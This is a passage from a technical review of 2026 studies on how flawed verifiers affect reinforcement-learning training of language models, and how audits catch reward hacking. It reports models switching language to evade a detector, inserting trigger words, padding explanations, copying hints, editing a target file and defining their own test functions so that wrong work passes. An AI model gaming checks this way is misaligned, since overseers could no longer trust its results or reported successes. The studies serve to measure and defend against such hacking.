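In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. Almost every correct answer failed at first, but $J$ was still slightly positive, and both models eventually learned the arithmetic. Qwen got past the verifier by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by inserting repetitive English words that confused the detector. If a verifier rejected every response in a subject area, the policy could learn nothing there, because no change to its responses would get them accepted.

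### Triggers that sometimes fail

Making the "python" trigger less reliable greatly reduced its effect. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began recovering around step 100, and ended lower than in the clean run. When the trigger worked half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly delayed.

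Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. But conditional advantage depends on true rewards, so it does not change with how often the trigger works. A likelier reason is that correct arithmetic can earn more reward than the trigger. A wrong response with a trigger that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5. That is more than arithmetic earns when the policy gets 20% of its sums right, but less than it earns once the policy gets more than half of them right. With a trigger that works 80% of the time, arithmetic earns more only above 80% accuracy, and the policy may abandon arithmetic before it gets there.

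### Accepting answers on one side only

Training with a verifier that accepts approximate answers plateaued. Within about 50 steps, the false-positive rate was close to 1, so nearly every response passed. The researchers then halved the accepted interval, so that the verifier accepted only wrong answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The halved interval lets through strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training ended with lower true accuracy, especially for OLMo.

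Suppose the true answer is 100 and a policy's outputs are spread evenly within 5 of some central value. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, outputs centered on 100 always pass, so the labels don't push the center away from 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, outputs centered on 100 fail about half the time, while outputs centered on 105 always pass. The narrower interval rewards a consistent overestimate, yet it would score better in an audit that counts false positives before training.

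### Occasional use of a correct verifier

The researchers also alternated the flawed verifier with a correct one. For errors that led to a plateau, using the correct verifier once every 10 steps removed most of the damage. For "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, but using the correct verifier every second step prevented it.

In most cases, the policy kept the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and contributed no signal, so the policy learned only from steps that used the correct verifier. This helps when a correct check is available but takes a lot of resources to run. A falling false-positive rate would be a poor test of whether the remedy works, since the rate still rose to 1 in most of these runs.

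### Explanations judged by their outcome alone

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a set of rules allows or blocks requests from software agents. The model is given a decision and has to explain it, so the quality of its reasons matters. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations and find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that determines the decision regardless of the other features and contains none that could be removed.

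This program, the exact oracle, scores an explanation by the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision word. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. Suppose the only minimal reason for a block is that the request sends credentials to a public website. An explanation that cites just those two features scores 1. One that cites all ten features has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

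The seven degraded verifiers each change one part of this score:

- Outcome-only checks just the decision word, such as "blocked".
- Sufficiency checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision.
- Recall-only ignores irrelevant citations.
- Extraction noise randomly changes which features count as cited.
- Coarse taxonomy treats related features as the same one.
- Stale policy leaves out one of the rules.
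- LLM judge uses a language model to identify the cited features.

### Selection error

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error. They wrote test explanations of known quality, took pairs with different true scores, and counted how often the verifier gave the worse one the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, which is about chance. Most of this error came from ties, because good and bad explanations usually contain the same decision word.

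For a pass-or-fail verifier with random errors, selection error is another way of writing $J$. Take one correct response and one wrong one. The verifier accepts only the wrong one with probability $(1-t)f$, and it gives both the same verdict with probability $tf+(1-t)(1-f)$. Adding half of the second figure to the first gives

$$\text{selection error} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one with $J=0$ has a selection error of 0.5. Selection error also works for graded scores, where $J$ has no direct meaning.

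### Training against the seven verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps using REINFORCE with group-relative advantages and eight explanations per step. The exact oracle scored every explanation but did not influence training. The table gives the true score on 96 requests under rules not used in training, and the model scored 0.731 before training. The selection errors come from a second audit on the training rules, where the outcome-only verifier's error was 0.453 instead of 0.504.

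| Training verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Stale policy | 0.066 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
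| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | 0.714 |

(Two scores are from two seeds.)

The sufficiency verifier produced clear reward hacking. In one run it scored the final explanations at 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, because an explanation that cites nearly all of them is always sufficient. In the other run, the number of features cited per explanation rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The recall-only verifier also led the model to cite extra features. Explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

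The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because almost every explanation already contained the right decision word and got full marks. This left 137 of the 150 steps with no score differences to learn from. Mathematics is less prone to this failure because a correct final answer is much harder to produce than a decision word. The failure would still occur once the policy solved nearly every problem, even if its reasoning was still poor.

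The 15% extraction noise applies to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations had at least one feature misread. This makes it a poor comparison with the flip rates that Plesner and colleagues found tolerable. The optimiser mattered as well. With an earlier setup that used smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on gradient size, the same 15% noise reduced the true score to 0.083. That setup was unreliable even with the exact verifier, where the score fell to 0.401 on one seed.

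The coarse taxonomy, stale rules and LLM judge did little harm. Their scores were sometimes far from the true ones, but they ranked explanations nearly correctly, and training within groups depends mostly on the ranking.

### How well an audit predicts the damage

As the table shows, selection error only partly predicts how much damage a verifier does. The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier, because it rarely produced an update. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps that change the policy. They fit separate lines for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and pessimistic ones. At the same value of this product, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

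They made this fit after the runs it describes, and later runs did not reproduce its numbers. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency verifier always reduced the true score relative to exact training, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and several planned tests failed to explain the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same product, although the ratio was very uncertain.

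Arunkumar and colleagues present their audit as an answer to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which found that initial error rates do not predict the outcome. The two results are compatible because the audit tested padded explanations, the behaviour that the policy later learned. An audit of the arithmetic checker would have found the "python" error only if someone had thought to include invented code.

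### What should carry over to DPO

The role of $J$ carries over to the way DPO pairs are built. If a pipeline draws one accepted and one rejected response at random, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of inverted ones is

$$J\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, the average DPO step therefore favours correct responses if $J$ is positive and wrong ones if it is negative.

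The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning is less likely to carry over to offline DPO. Rad et al. and Plesner et al. drew new errors throughout training, so errors on the same problem could cancel out. Offline DPO repeats the same labels in every epoch, so the policy could memorise the wrong ones. A whole-group flip, the mildest error under GRPO, would invert every pair from the affected problem for the entire run.

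Trigger words could also be a problem in stored data, even though the policy cannot search for new ones. In the batch of 200 responses, the "python" trigger would appear in 10 of the 48 accepted responses (21%) and in none of the 152 rejected ones. In every pair with the trigger, it would be in the chosen response, so DPO would keep training the policy to favour it.

A trigger that works half the time might do more harm under offline DPO than under GRPO. It would appear in 5 of 43 accepted responses (12%) and 5 of 157 rejected ones (3%), so the pairs would still favour it. Under GRPO, the trigger loses its advantage over arithmetic as the policy's arithmetic improves, but DPO's stored pairs still compare it with the starting policy's weaker arithmetic. Sampling new pairs between rounds should correct this, provided the policy has not already stopped doing arithmetic.

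Most of the outcome-only verifier's selection errors are ties, which the pipeline drops, so its selection error of about 0.5 would not mean that half of its DPO pairs were inverted. These predictions follow from the loss and the pairing rule, and none of the four studies tested any of them with DPO.

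## False passes in test suites, and audits to catch them

Errors in an ordinary test suite are accidental, and they may do less harm than errors planted on purpose. In a 2026 experiment on MBPP, false passes inflated the training reward but barely affected the policy. Another 2026 experiment used a task built to have an easy exploit, and there rewarding false passes eliminated nearly all of the policy's correct answers. Both experiments used GRPO.

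### Leaky tests on MBPP

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two sets of GRPO runs that differ only in the tests behind the reward. One set used the original MBPP tests, about three per task. The other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both sets trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds. The author preregistered the question and criteria for the main comparison. A false pass here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

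Before training, the author sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both the original and the extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4. Leakiness predicted well which tasks would have false passes rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

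The runs trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 new tasks, scored with the extra tests, their accuracy was only 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval for this difference runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, within the 1.5-point loss the author had set as the limit.

False passes account for nearly all the extra reward. In the runs on the original tests, 8.8% of the policy's programs were false passes. Without them, 50.0% passed, about the same as the 50.4% in the runs on the extra tests.

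### Why the policy was barely affected

Training rewarded errors that the policy already made, but did not make them more common. False passes made up about 15% of rewarded programs in both the first and the last quarter of the run. The author also sampled untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false passes. On 9 of them, the task's typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'.

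GRPO also did little to favour false passes over correct programs, since it gives both the same weight when they occur in the same group. It favoured false passes only in groups where they were the only passes, which made up 11.9% of groups with any pass. Over all tasks, the original tests accepted about 18% of the programs that failed the extra tests and nearly all of those that passed them. The difference between these two acceptance rates, $J$, is therefore about 0.8, which is high enough for the policy to keep improving if the errors behave roughly like random ones.

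The bugs had little in common either. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 of the programs that were actually wrong were different, so the policy probably had no trick it could carry over to other tasks.

The author checked all 2,821 apparent false passes against written rules and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. Most of the others failed the extra tests because of problems with the tests, such as invalid inputs or a faulty reference solution. For example, one task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string, and the extra tests expect 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1.

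Two other small models gave similar results during training. Neither showed an increase in false passes over 800 steps, although for one of them the test could have missed a rise of about four points. The effect of training on the original tests is less clear for leaky held-out tasks, where the first model did 1.6 points worse after training but one of the other models did 1.4 points better.

### What repairing the tests achieves

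The 18 worst of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false passes. This count comes from the existing runs, and nobody retrained a model after repairing only those 18. Some of the 18 rank high because the extra tests are faulty, so a repair would have to fix both the original tests and the extra ones.

Stricter tests had a similar effect on a larger model. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues. At least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong patches lowered training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points but didn't detectably change held-out scores. This is only weak evidence that false passes are harmless, because three quarters of the known ones remained.

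Better tests did improve the policy in one case. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on programming-contest problems. They wrote tests designed to catch errors in nearly correct programs and selected a varied set. The model scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 65.4% when trained with the original tests. Adding a small reward for programs that passed only some tests raised the score to 68.4%. Solving contest problems often depends on handling unusual inputs, which may make thorough tests more valuable there than on MBPP.

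New tests can reject correct programs. For example, some of the generated tests in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) require programs to handle inputs outside the problem's specification.

### A verifier that checks two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) introduces a task in which a false pass is easy to produce. The model uses a table of rules to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, then gives the resulting 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt contains a hint with the correct last pair but at least one earlier error, so copying the hint always produces a wrong answer that passes.

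The starting model, Qwen2-0.5B, was finetuned first on correct solutions and then with added examples that copy the hint, so that it could both solve problems and copy hints. The final 80 updates used a mix of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table gives averages over five seeds on new prompts.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
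|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The hacked share is the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. Call it $h$, and let $u$ be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. Assuming no false negatives, the share of correct responses is

$$p = u(1-h)$$

Moya and colleagues show that reward hacking, with $u$ rising while $p$ falls, happens during training exactly when, at some moment,

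$$u\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. At the start of this experiment, raising acceptance by one point would add about 0.44 points of correct answers if the hacked share stayed the same. A rise of more than about 0.63 points in the hacked share would outweigh that gain.

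A second condition determines whether the hacked share grows at all. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of genuine passes, hacks and rejected responses. The hacked share grows when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + h\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if making genuine passes more likely than rejected responses also favours hacks over genuine passes. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the condition is that hacks are more common than genuine passes. Training then raises each accepted response's parameter in proportion to that response's probability, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

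### Why the two outcomes differ

The initial share of hacks among accepted responses is a likely reason. It was 56% in the digit task but only about 15% on MBPP. Moya and colleagues varied this share in simulations with a simple policy, keeping the initial acceptance rate at two thirds. Correctness rose throughout when the share started at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. These thresholds depend on the gradients, so they don't give a safe level for other tasks.

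The hack was also the same for every prompt in the digit task. Each time the policy earned reward by copying a hint, it became more likely to copy the next one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a related distinction between false passes that arise passively from weak tests and those that a model actively exploits. The MBPP errors are passive. Copying the hint is closer to the planted trigger words that destroyed arithmetic skills in earlier experiments.

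The average error rate does not explain the collapse. The digit verifier accepted every correct answer and 56% of wrong ones at the start, so $J$ was about 0.44. Random errors at that rate would only have slowed learning. Training length does not explain it either, since the MBPP runs were far longer. The studies also differ in model, task and optimiser settings, and no language-model experiment varied the starting mix and the type of hack separately.

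### Choosing which responses to audit

A fall in the share of correct answers would not be visible in the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that, without other knowledge of the task, one cannot tell from the prompts, responses and verdicts whether any accepted responses are wrong. Detecting hacks therefore requires outside information, such as an audit in which a stronger verifier checks some of the accepted responses.

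The digit-task experiment used audits to compute a correction that makes hacks less likely and is meant to leave the acceptance rate unchanged. If a quarter of accepted responses are audited, each hack found counts four times to account for hacks in the unaudited responses. Auditing a quarter raised correctness to 95.2% with an average of 72 audits per run, while auditing every accepted response raised it to 97.2% with an average of 292.6.

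Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compared ways of spending a limited number of audits during GRPO. In one of their tasks, Countdown-Code, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it also writes the file that states the target and can pass by changing it. In the other, based on LeetCode programming problems, it can define its own test function, which the grader then runs. Training started from models in which about a quarter of responses were already hacks. The main designs were:

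- Low-pass first: audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses, until the budget runs out.
- Random groups: audit whole groups in random order.
- Inverse probability: audit each accepted response with a fixed probability, and increase the penalty for a caught hack to make up for those that escape.
- Full audit: check every accepted response.

The low-pass rule works because GRPO gives a pass the most weight when it is the only one in its group. Auditing groups with few passes therefore corrects a larger error per check.

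The penalty for a caught hack matters as well. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. If a caught hack also gets 0.2, a group whose only passes were hacks ends up with equal rewards and no update. Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it:

$$0.2-(1.2-0.2) = -0.8$$

Training then pushes the policy away from the hacks. On LeetCode, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left the hacking rate at 46.4% when caught hacks received the failure reward and at 0.04% when they received the reflected penalty.

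### The inverse-probability correction in numbers

With an audit probability of 0.28, a hack in Countdown-Code escapes 72% of the time and keeps its reward of 1.2. For its average reward to be −0.8, a caught hack must get

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8-1.2}{0.28} \approx -5.94$$

The average reward is then $0.28\times(-5.94)+0.72\times1.2\approx-0.8$, the same as in a full audit, but each update is noisy because it depends on which hacks the audit happens to catch.

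Dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the correction. Suppose a group has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. The caught hack gets a weight of −2.42, each uncaught hack gets +0.59, and each failure gets +0.17. The large penalty increases the standard deviation, which limits the weight on the caught hack. Training still favours the uncaught hacks over the failures.

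The table shows runs on Countdown-Code with one seed, all using the reflected penalty. The percentages cover training responses in the last 10 of 40 steps. The audit budget was 28% of accepted responses, except in the full audit.

| Audit design | Hacks | Correct | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass first | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Random groups | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Inverse probability, no division | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
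| Inverse probability, with division | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Full audit | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Random auditing used more checks because the audit budget is a share of accepted responses, and more responses passed as hacking spread. Over three seeds, low-pass auditing stayed within about two points of a full audit on held-out problems and scored 6.1 to 11.8 points higher than inverse-probability auditing without division. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores of inverse-probability auditing partly to noise. Another correction, applied to whole groups, has the same average update as a full audit but scored 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than low-pass auditing.

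On LeetCode, low-pass auditing cut hacking to at most 0.2% in all three seeds, while auditing random groups left it at 36% to 52%. Low-pass auditing also needed about half as many audits. An audit budget of 10% of accepted responses left hacking above 40%, but 20% was enough.

Held-out accuracy on LeetCode was about the same with both designs, even though the policies trained with random groups hacked about half the held-out problems. On LeetCode, a model can define its own test function and still solve the problem, but in the digit task, copying the hint always gives a wrong answer. Whether a hack replaces a correct solution may therefore matter as much as how often it occurs.

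The audit correction from the digit task did badly in Countdown-Code, where hacking rose to 64.8% in a single run with an adapted version. The method leaves the reward for hacks in place and relies on a separate correction to outweigh it, which evidently did not happen here. All these results also depend on a reliable stronger verifier. If that verifier misses some hacks, the policy could learn to use those instead.

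### What an audit would do for DPO pairs

None of these studies used DPO, so the benefit of auditing for DPO is an inference. In offline DPO, a developer could audit accepted responses once, before building the pairs, and use only confirmed ones as chosen responses. This would not require an inverse-probability weight. A false pass caught by the audit could serve as the rejected response, which would train the policy directly against that error.

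The table applies this to the LLM verifier from MATH-500, assuming that the audit makes no mistakes and that rejected responses still come only from those the original verifier did not pass.

| Pass rate | Right order, no audit | Right order, audited | Both correct, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.0% | 31.3% | 68.7% |

On the hard prompt, it would take an average of 4.6 audits to find a chosen response that is actually correct. On the easy prompt, the audit would remove the inverted pairs but barely change the share of pairs in the right order, because most rejected responses there are correct and the audit doesn't cover them. The audit would change nothing for a rule checker whose only errors are false negatives. Recovering wrongly rejected responses requires auditing rejections as well.

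In the SWE-Gym experiment, false negatives mattered more than false passes. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the tasks the base model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, for example by calling a private function that the issue never mentions. For one task, adding one sentence stating the missing requirement raised the model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. They then trained on a set with such tasks repaired or removed, matched to the original set in size and difficulty, and held-out scores were 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Dropping the tasks the model never solved gave no such gain, because many of the flawed tasks were ones it sometimes solved.
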